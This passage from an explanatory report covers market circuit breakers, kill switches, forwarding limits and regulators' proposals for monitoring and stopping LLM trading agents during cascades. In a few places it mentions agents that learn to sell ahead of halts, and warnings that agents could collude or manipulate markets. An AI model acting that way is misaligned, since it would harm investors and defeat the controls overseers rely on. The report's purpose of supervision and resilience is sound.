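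The record of sources would be more useful. If it showed that 27 of the firm's 30 sell orders in the past minute depended on the same announcement, the firm would know how heavily it was relying on that document and could check it first. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 trading designs they reviewed both recorded where information came from and checked it against a second source before acting. A genuine collapse in profits would produce the same 27 orders, however, so the count can't show whether the announcement is wrong.

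## What can stop a cascade once it is detected?

Knowing that 27 of 30 sell orders depend on one announcement helps a firm only if something can hold the orders back. An automatic stop detects a problem and acts on it. Knight Capital had something close to a detector on the day of its loss in August 2012. Before trading opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error, according to the SEC's order, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the firm lost about $10 million a minute on average. A stop within five seconds would have prevented nearly all of the loss, while holding a ten-minute meeting first would have cost about $100 million.

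### Stopping the whole market

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m., and each can stop trading only once a day.

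A 7% fall in the S&P 500 is easy to measure, but it doesn't show the cause, and many cascades never produce one. Knight's orders hardly moved the index, and neither would the collapse of one airline's shares. On 6 May 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the Dow never reached. Today's 7% rule would have stopped trading only in the last minutes of the fall, when the S&P 500 was approaching its low of about 8.6% down. A shortage of buyers, not the day's total loss, triggered the separate pause in E-mini futures.

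The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices ended lower than at the halt, but they never fell far enough to reach the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market. This is hard to prove because nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt. Three of the halts came within minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so they interrupted a justified repricing. They may still have been useful, because a pause gives buyers time to find money and check prices whether or not programs are amplifying the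 fall.

China's experience was much worse. Its breaker took effect at the start of 2016 and followed the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A move of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index passed both thresholds, reaching the second less than ten minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it passed both again before ten in the morning, after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

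The narrow gap between the thresholds was an obvious flaw. After the first pause, a further fall of about 2.1% was enough to end the day's trading, whereas the American index has to fall another 6.5% just to reach the second pause. A weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders were also pushing Chinese shares down that week. The breaker was therefore not the only cause of the fall, although the regulator acknowledged that it had produced a "magnet effect".

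### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The *magnet effect* is a tendency for prices to move faster towards a threshold because traders expect a halt there. Suppose an investor must raise cash today and the index is down 6.5%. If a halt might prevent her from selling later, she will sell now, and if enough investors do the same, their selling will trigger the halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this effect in 1994. In a more recent model, Hui Chen and co-authors found that investors who had borrowed to buy shares would reduce their holdings before a halt because they could not do so during one. A breaker could therefore make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

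A fall in prices towards a threshold is not enough to show a magnet effect, because prices may be falling for other reasons. If prices moved up and down in equal random steps, an index down 6.5% would have an even chance of reaching −7% before it recovered to −6%. A magnet effect would make reaching −7% first more likely, but so would continuing bad news. A good test has to compare price movements near the threshold with similar movements where no threshold applies.

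The results differ between markets. On the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where daily limits kept a share within 7% of its previous close, Cho and co-authors (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, so the pattern fits a rush to buy better than a panic. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction before trading resumed. The American working group also found no significant sign of a magnet effect in March 2020.

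One explanation is that traders mind a brief pause much less than losing the rest of the trading day. This would fit the quick second halts in China and the calmer results in Spain and the United States, but the comparison is only suggestive because there have been so few market-wide halts. These studies also did not include LLM agents. An agent that knows the halt rules, or has learned through trial and reward that selling early is profitable, could sell sooner than a person would.

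### Stopping one share, and then hundreds

The Limit Up-Limit Down rule, which pauses trading in single stocks and didn't catch the slow fall in Wang and Saxena's simulation, sets different price bands for different shares. The band is 5% on either side of the recent average price for companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices and for many exchange-traded funds, 10% for most other shares, and at least 20% for those priced at $3 or less. For large companies, the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. The rule applies only during the main session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

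Pauses that make sense for individual shares can do harm in combination. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the rule caused 1,278 pauses in 471 American shares and funds, with most of the pauses in exchange-traded funds. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or had paused, so arbitrageurs could neither calculate what a fund was worth nor hedge a purchase. Many stayed out of the market, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Each pause protected one security from a bad price but also removed a price that traders needed for another, much as the futures pause did to sterling in 2016.

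Stopping trading on only one exchange can also send orders elsewhere. In May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast, while other exchanges kept trading the same shares with fewer buyers. Regulators therefore made later pauses in single shares apply to every exchange at once. Gaps remain between time zones and product types. In March 2020 S&P 500 futures could not fall more than 5% overnight, and when they reached that limit, traders looked to SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY had no such limit before the stock market opened, and it fell further.

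Halting all the markets at once closes these gaps but leaves investors unable to sell or hedge in them. Investors who need cash for a margin payment may then sell whatever still trades, such as foreign shares or bonds, and spread the selling pressure to those markets.

### Controls inside a firm

A trading firm can stop its orders before they reach an exchange. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker, not its customer, must control these checks. The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight and resulted in a $12 million penalty.

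Power Peg sent large numbers of small orders, so checking each one separately would not have stopped it. A firm also has to check their total. RTS 6, the EU's standard for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, therefore requires limits on price, order size and number of messages, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. RTS 6 also requires a *kill function* that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses.

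A kill function does not reverse trades. If Knight had cancelled every open order after 20 minutes, it would still have held large, unwanted long and short positions. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and a warning that staff can dismiss is a weak defence. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but no limit rejected the whole order, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the day. Because the program sold slowly, it had sold only $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it received, when the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices briefly fell. According to British regulators, a pop-up had shown the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible and the trader could override them.

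Many AI trading systems seem to lack even these basic controls. Wang and Saxena examined seven trading designs with published code and found that none enforced a loss or position limit outside the LLM. They also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting AI failures. Banks would not run academic code, and the survey figure combines two shortcomings, so neither result shows how many live trading agents could not be stopped.

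### Limits on forwarding and sharing

Messaging services can slow a rumour by limiting how many people each user can forward it to. After false rumours on WhatsApp contributed to lynchings in India in 2018, the company limited forwarding there to five chats at a time, and extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that were already at least five forwards away from the original sender. WhatsApp can't read the encrypted messages, so it relies on a counter sent with each one, and the limit applies whether or not the message is true.

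The counter takes time to reach its threshold. Suppose one member of each chat forwards a rumour to five new chats. The fifth round of forwarding alone reaches 5⁵, or 3,125, chats before the stricter limit applies. Each chat then leads to one more instead of five, so the reproduction number drops from 5 to 1. If only one chat in five contains someone who forwards the rumour, the limit lowers it from 1 to 0.2 instead, and the rumour dies out quickly. However, a user can get around the limit by forwarding the message repeatedly, or reset the counter by copying the text into a new message.

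WhatsApp reported that its 2019 limit had reduced forwarding by 25%, and that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within weeks of the 2020 change. The limit itself explains part of the second drop, because if everyone had previously chosen five chats, a limit of one would cut each round of forwarding by 80% even if people were just as eager to share. The 70% figure also counts messages of every kind, so it doesn't show how many false ones people stopped seeing. Philipe Melo and co-authors simulated the spread of messages using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found in 2019 that forwarding limits could delay a message considerably but not stop highly viral content. A delay is still useful if a correction arrives in the meantime.

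Other platforms add *friction*, an extra step before a user can share. In October 2020, before the American election, Twitter began prompting users to add a comment before reposting. The company reported that overall sharing fell by 20%, and it dropped the prompt in December. Like a forwarding limit, the prompt slowed true posts as well as false ones. In an online experiment by the psychologist Lisa Fazio (2020), asking people to explain how they knew a headline was true or false made them less willing to share false headlines but had little effect on true ones. The experiment measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

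### Stopping too early or too late

A false halt prevents people from trading or hides true news, while a late halt lets the cascade continue. A lower threshold stops cascades sooner but causes more false halts. Suppose that in one year a share makes ten ordinary moves of 5%, two ordinary moves of 7%, and one runaway fall of 1% a minute. Raising the threshold from 5% to 7% cuts the false halts from twelve to two, but the runaway fall then lasts two minutes longer and goes two percentage points deeper.

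How much evidence a stop needs depends mainly on what it does. A five-minute pause in one share does little harm, so it can have a sensitive trigger. Closing the market for the day, as China's second threshold did, needs much stronger evidence. In media, asking users to open an article before they share it is a mild response to a doubtful story. Deleting the story is more serious, because it could be an accurate warning about a flood or a gunman that people may need within minutes. A trading halt can also be right for one investor and wrong for another. Someone about to sell in panic benefits from a pause, while someone who must meet a margin payment by noon may not.

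### A market-wide stop for AI agents

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the question of whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said this could be explored through the Bank's work with other institutions on simulated markets, which is meant to show which features of agents' design lead to herding. She posed it as a research question, alongside whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and gave no threshold or procedure. CNA's news report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, listed the guardrails among measures "under consideration", which is somewhat firmer than her wording.

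The first gap is that it is unclear who would trigger the stop. An ordinary circuit breaker triggers automatically when an index falls far enough. An exchange, a broker, a regulator and the company that supplies a model could each block something different. A supplier could stop its model from answering, but that might also cut off customers who use it for unrelated work. A broker could refuse orders from its own agent accounts, but agents at other brokers would keep running. An exchange could reject all agents' orders on its own market if it could recognise them. European rules already require firms to record a code for the algorithm that made an investment decision, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm relies on an LLM. An exchange may also have no way to recognise an order from a private investor's agent.

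It is just as unclear what evidence would justify a stop. Breeden refers to *faulty* models, and no one can tell from a falling price whether a model is faulty. Regulators took almost five months to explain the May 2010 crash, but a stop would have to take effect in seconds or minutes. A fault may also be the wrong thing to look for, since the simulated headline crashes could happen without one. A trigger based only on price would remove the need to prove a fault, but it would differ from existing circuit breakers mainly in whom it stopped.

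The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among outside experts advising the Bank about how agents may make decisions too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to work as intended. Some members also asked whether a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. In a market, one such function is buying when others sell. Gemini's agents often bought during the simulated falls, so stopping all AI agents would have removed some of the buyers along with the sellers.

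A cascade could also spread to accounts that a trading halt doesn't cover. An agent that can't sell its owner's shares, for example, might still be able to move her deposits. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that even legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

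A rule for stopping agents also needs to cover the positions they already hold. Suppose an agent has bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall. If the stop comes between the two trades, the owner is left with a risk she never meant to take. The rule could allow trades that reduce risk, but someone would have to define these in advance, and for most shareholders the obvious way to reduce risk is to sell. It could instead hand control to the owners, but many of them may not be watching. Closing all the positions automatically would be worse, because it would sell the agents' shares all at once, as the stop-loss orders did in simulation.

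The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. It also regards liability and compensation for automated transactions that go wrong as unresolved. If an agent were frozen halfway through a hedge, it would be unclear who should pay for its owner's loss.

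## Who can observe the whole network?

Freezing only the faulty agents would require knowing which accounts use the same model and have read the same report, and nobody holds that information in one place. Suppose a false story about an airline appears on a social network at 10:00. A chatbot repeats it in a summary a minute later, thousands of private investors' agents read the summary, and by 10:04 the airline's shares have fallen 8%. Nearly every step leaves a record, but the records belong to different organisations.

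| | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm or broker | Its own orders, and what its agents read if it logs their inputs | Why other firms are selling |
| Exchange | Every order on its own market | What prompted an order |
| Social network | Posts, shares and what its recommender showed to whom | Whether a reader then traded |
| Model provider | Text sent to its servers and the model's replies | Whether a reply became an order |
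| Financial supervisor | Orders and trades that firms must report | The story, model or instructions behind them |
| Media regulator | Data that platforms publish or must hand over | Trading accounts |

Chiodo and Müller make the same point about algorithms in general. At best, those who deploy an algorithm know what it does, and those who run a market or platform know how the algorithms on it interact.

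The model provider might know more than either. An agent sends the model a story and gets back a decision to sell, so the provider's servers briefly hold both. If 5,000 agents sent the airline story within three minutes and received the same decision, the provider could in principle notice before any regulator did. But it would have to search its customers' confidential requests, and it may not keep those requests or may have promised not to search them. A company that releases its model for anyone to download can't see the requests or the decisions when a trading firm runs the model on its own computers.

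### What supervisors record

The US Consolidated Audit Trail is the most complete record of share trading. The SEC ordered it in 2012, after the long effort to reconstruct the crash of 6 May 2010. It tracks every order for shares and listed options across all exchanges, from the broker that receives it to its execution or cancellation. It does not cover futures, so if that crash happened again, it would show arbitrageurs' sales of SPY but not their purchases of E-mini futures.

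Regulators can use the audit trail to investigate an event afterward, but not to intervene while it is happening. Firms report by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators receive the fully corrected data on the fifth day after the trade. Brokers' clocks may differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, so two brokers' clocks can be 100 milliseconds apart. When two programs at different brokers react within that interval, the record can't reliably show which one acted first. Running the system was expected to cost about $250 million in 2024. In 2025, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report most customers' names and addresses because of concerns about privacy and hacking.

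Britain's Financial Conduct Authority receives about a billion rows of data a day, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The regulator is building an AI "market first responder agent" to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their transactions, and expects it to speed up the search for market abuse. But the agent can't analyse a transaction until the firm reports it, and firms have until the end of the next working day to do so.

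Records of suppliers are even less detailed. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, set out indicators for tracking the adoption of AI in finance and firms' dependence on a few suppliers. These indicators could show that 40 banks use one company's models, but not that agents at 30 of those banks read the same headline on a given morning. They are still useful for common-cause failures. The Bank of England said recent outages of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed the danger of relying on one provider of critical software, as Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

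### The link from media to traders

An ordinary order record shows who sent the order, what it was for, and when it was sent. It has no field for the reason, so nobody can look up which sellers had read the United Airlines story or the Associated Press tweet.

Chatbots make this link harder to follow because they stand between the publisher and the investor. About 80% of relatively inexperienced investors between 18 and 40 have used AI to help with their investments, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). But tools that give general information instead of a personal recommendation fall outside British financial regulation, as the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2026. If a chatbot repeated the airline story to 100,000 people, its owner might have no duty to report it to a financial regulator.

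Official responsibilities are divided in the same way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists Rathi as a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, but lists nobody from the media regulator Ofcom. Rathi said the FCA works with Ofcom where their responsibilities overlap. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets out expectations for social media platforms that want to offer AI agents for financial services, but not for platforms that only carry the rumour.

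A partial remedy would be to require firms to store, with each automated order, a list of the documents the agent had just read. A supervisor investigating the fall in the airline's share price could then count how many sell orders came from agents that had read the false story. If 7,000 out of 10,000 orders did, the story would be a likely cause. The lists would not prove that it caused the sales, because an agent may read dozens of documents and ignore most of them. They would also miss people who read the story and sold by hand, and programs that reacted only to the price.

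### What supervisors said in late 2026

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. He named herding as a possible risk, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that if the Bank saw something worrying, it would tend to tell the firms involved before speaking to regulators. That procedure works well for a danger that develops over months, but only if the Bank can detect it during that time.

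By November 2026 Hall was warning more specifically that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Business Quarter reports that in that month his committee considered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions. A supervisor would need to know what the agents read to detect a common-cause failure in the first case, and which agents reacted to which others to detect a cascade in the second.

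Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve also warned in November that greater reliance on AI models could cause herding, and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. He added that a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer authorised an agent that tries to use her account. CNA reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. The worries it mentions from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. All of these could happen without trading agents setting one another off, so the 87% figure is weak support for Barr's warnings.

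None of these officials reported a market cascade caused by AI agents, and they disagree about how much needs to change. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The FCA wants to make full use of its present powers before it asks for more, Legal 500 reports. It also plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution. If that framework gave every agent a label to include with its orders, exchanges could at least tell which orders came from agents.

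### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller propose a register of important algorithms, recording what each one does, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. They would start with the largest and riskiest systems, because registering every algorithm would be impossible. They would also license developers or deployers, who would have to pass a test in safe design and could lose the licence if their work caused harm.

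Much of their case rests on arithmetic. The number of possible pairs among N systems is

N(N − 1) / 2

so it grows roughly with the square of N. A hundred systems make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. Chiodo and Müller point out that the square also works in reverse. If regulators deal with 70% of the systems, they have dealt with 91% of the interactions.

The 91% figure is correct only if covering one system in a pair is enough. With 70 of the 100 systems covered, 2,415 pairs have both systems covered, 2,100 have one, and 435 have none, and the 91% includes the first two groups. Counting both groups is reasonable for an automatic shutoff, because a price ceiling at one bookseller would have stopped the climb. But a register would need to include both systems in a pair, because predicting a loop like the booksellers' requires knowing both rules. A register with 70% of the systems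 would contain both rules for only 49% of the pairs.

The number of pairs is also a poor measure of danger. A hundred programs that trade the same stock all affect one another through its price, so a regulator can watch much of their interaction in one place. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, cutting the number of DeepSeek agents from 200 to 100 removed about three-quarters of the pairs but reduced the proportion of runs that crashed from 92% to 2%. Order size and market depth mattered more than the number of pairs.

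Keeping entries up to date may cost more than creating them. An agent's behaviour can change when its owner rewrites a sentence of its instructions, as happened when Luna became a momentum trader. If owners changed the instructions of 10,000 agents once a week, the register would need 520,000 updates a year. Chiodo and Müller expect licences to be relatively cheap but give no cost estimate for either scheme.

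Firms are likely to object to revealing trade secrets. In 2015 the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, proposed to register more automated traders and to let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena. Firms protested, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020. Licensing has had more success on a small scale. Since 2017 the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms at American brokers have had to register as securities traders and pass an exam. This rule does not require anyone to publish an algorithm, but no one has shown that it made cascades rarer.

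Chiodo and Müller's third tool is a compulsory automatic shutoff, but it is hard to set one threshold for everybody. They suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital. Knight normally traded roughly $20 billion of shares a day, or about $50 million a minute, so that limit would also have stopped its normal trading.

### Stress tests for the whole system

When a firm runs its own stress test, it usually assumes that no other firm is selling. Suppose five funds each plan to sell $200 million of the same share in a crisis. Each calculates that its sale alone would lower the price by 2%, so all five pass their tests. If they sell together and the effect is proportional, the price falls by 10%, which may force them to sell more. Only someone who can see all five plans can find this problem.

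The Bank of England ran a test of this kind in which people made the decisions. From June 2023 it asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would act during a severe market shock, and combined their answers. The results, published in November 2024, showed that some firms expected to borrow money that banks would not have lent them. No firm could have discovered this alone, because each had made a sensible plan.

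A version with AI agents would replace the questionnaires with a simulated market. The supervisor would show every agent the same starting price and news, collect their orders, calculate the new price, and repeat the process with that price until the market settled or collapsed. The supervisor would need to know each agent's holdings, borrowing limits and speed, and the rules for trading halts. Firms could keep their models and instructions secret by connecting the agents to the test from their own computers.

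Staff would probably cost more than computing. The supervisor would need people to build a believable market, and firms would need people to connect their agents safely. If 1,000 agents each made a decision every four minutes, they would make about 97,500 decisions in a trading day of six and a half hours. At an assumed cost of one cent per decision, a hundred repetitions would cost less than $100,000.

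The main objection is that the agents in the test may not behave like those in the market. A firm could submit a cautious version, and a model might recognise a scenario based on a famous crash, as Gemini recognised the Associated Press tweet. The supervisor could check for a cautious version by replaying a recent day and comparing the agents' orders with those the firm actually sent. Private investors' agents are harder to include because their owners write the instructions. The Bank's earlier exercise took 17 months from launch to results, and a firm could replace the model behind its agents several times in that period.

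AllMind AI's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Bank of England is now testing AI risks through scenarios and simulations that focus on herding and sell-offs. This appears to be the closest thing to an official trial so far. The report also says that the Bank does not yet see advanced AI being used in ways that pose a systemic risk. A simulation would therefore have to rely on a guess about how widely firms and investors will use agents.

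### Reporting failures and near misses

A rare flaw is much easier to notice across many firms than at one. Suppose 50 firms use the same model, and in any month each has a 2% chance of catching an agent just before it acts on a misread table. A single firm would see this about once every four years on average and might dismiss it as an oddity, while the 50 firms together would see it about once a month.

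Firms now mostly keep such experiences to themselves. *AI in Finance*, from the Canadian AI research institute Mila, describes AI failures as a shared exposure because firms rely on the same outside models. However, it finds that most firms still build their defences separately. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for "better incident reporting, monitoring and follow up", according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*.

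The FCA said in October 2026 that reports of major incidents will have to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Including near misses would be a change. Today's General Counsel's *UK Regulator FCA Introduces New Incident Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a common British system for reporting serious operational disruptions, and under that system's guidance firms need not report near misses. The system does treat connected events with the same root cause as one series, including those that begin with a failure at a supplier, so its reports can already cover some common-cause failures.

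Incident-reporting rules built around service outages are less suited to emergent failures. In the simulated headline crash, each agent read a report of accounting fraud and sold, and no firm's service stopped working. A compliance officer would have nothing to report unless the rules also covered harmful actions by agents that were working correctly. A useful report would have to state the model and its version, the document the agent relied on, the action it took or nearly took, and anything that stopped it. If reports gave only the firm's name and the size of the loss, nobody could match one firm's near miss with another's.

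How much staff have to write and read depends on the threshold for reporting near misses. If 1,000 firms each reported two a week, the regulator would receive 104,000 reports a year. If firms reported only those that could have cost at least £10 million, the regulator would miss most of the small misreadings that reveal a shared flaw early.

Firms may also be reluctant to describe their mistakes to an authority that can fine them. According to OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, participants at a Canadian workshop in October 2025 could choose up to two of five ways to strengthen resilience against third-party AI risks. Mandatory incident reporting was the least popular, chosen by only 4%, while 52% chose new legislation for AI suppliers. The question concerned suppliers, so the other 96% didn't necessarily oppose reporting.

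Public databases can't fill the gap. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is based on a news article about Breeden's speech and has an AI-generated summary. The monitor listed the speech because it described a plausible harm, although nothing had failed. A database built from news will contain many warnings by prominent people and few of the near misses that only a firm's own staff know about.

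Aviation has a better model. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report dangerous mistakes in confidence to a programme run by the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if they are reported promptly. Under the FCA's plan, firms would report to the body that also enforces the rules, so a firm might hesitate to describe a near miss that revealed weak controls.
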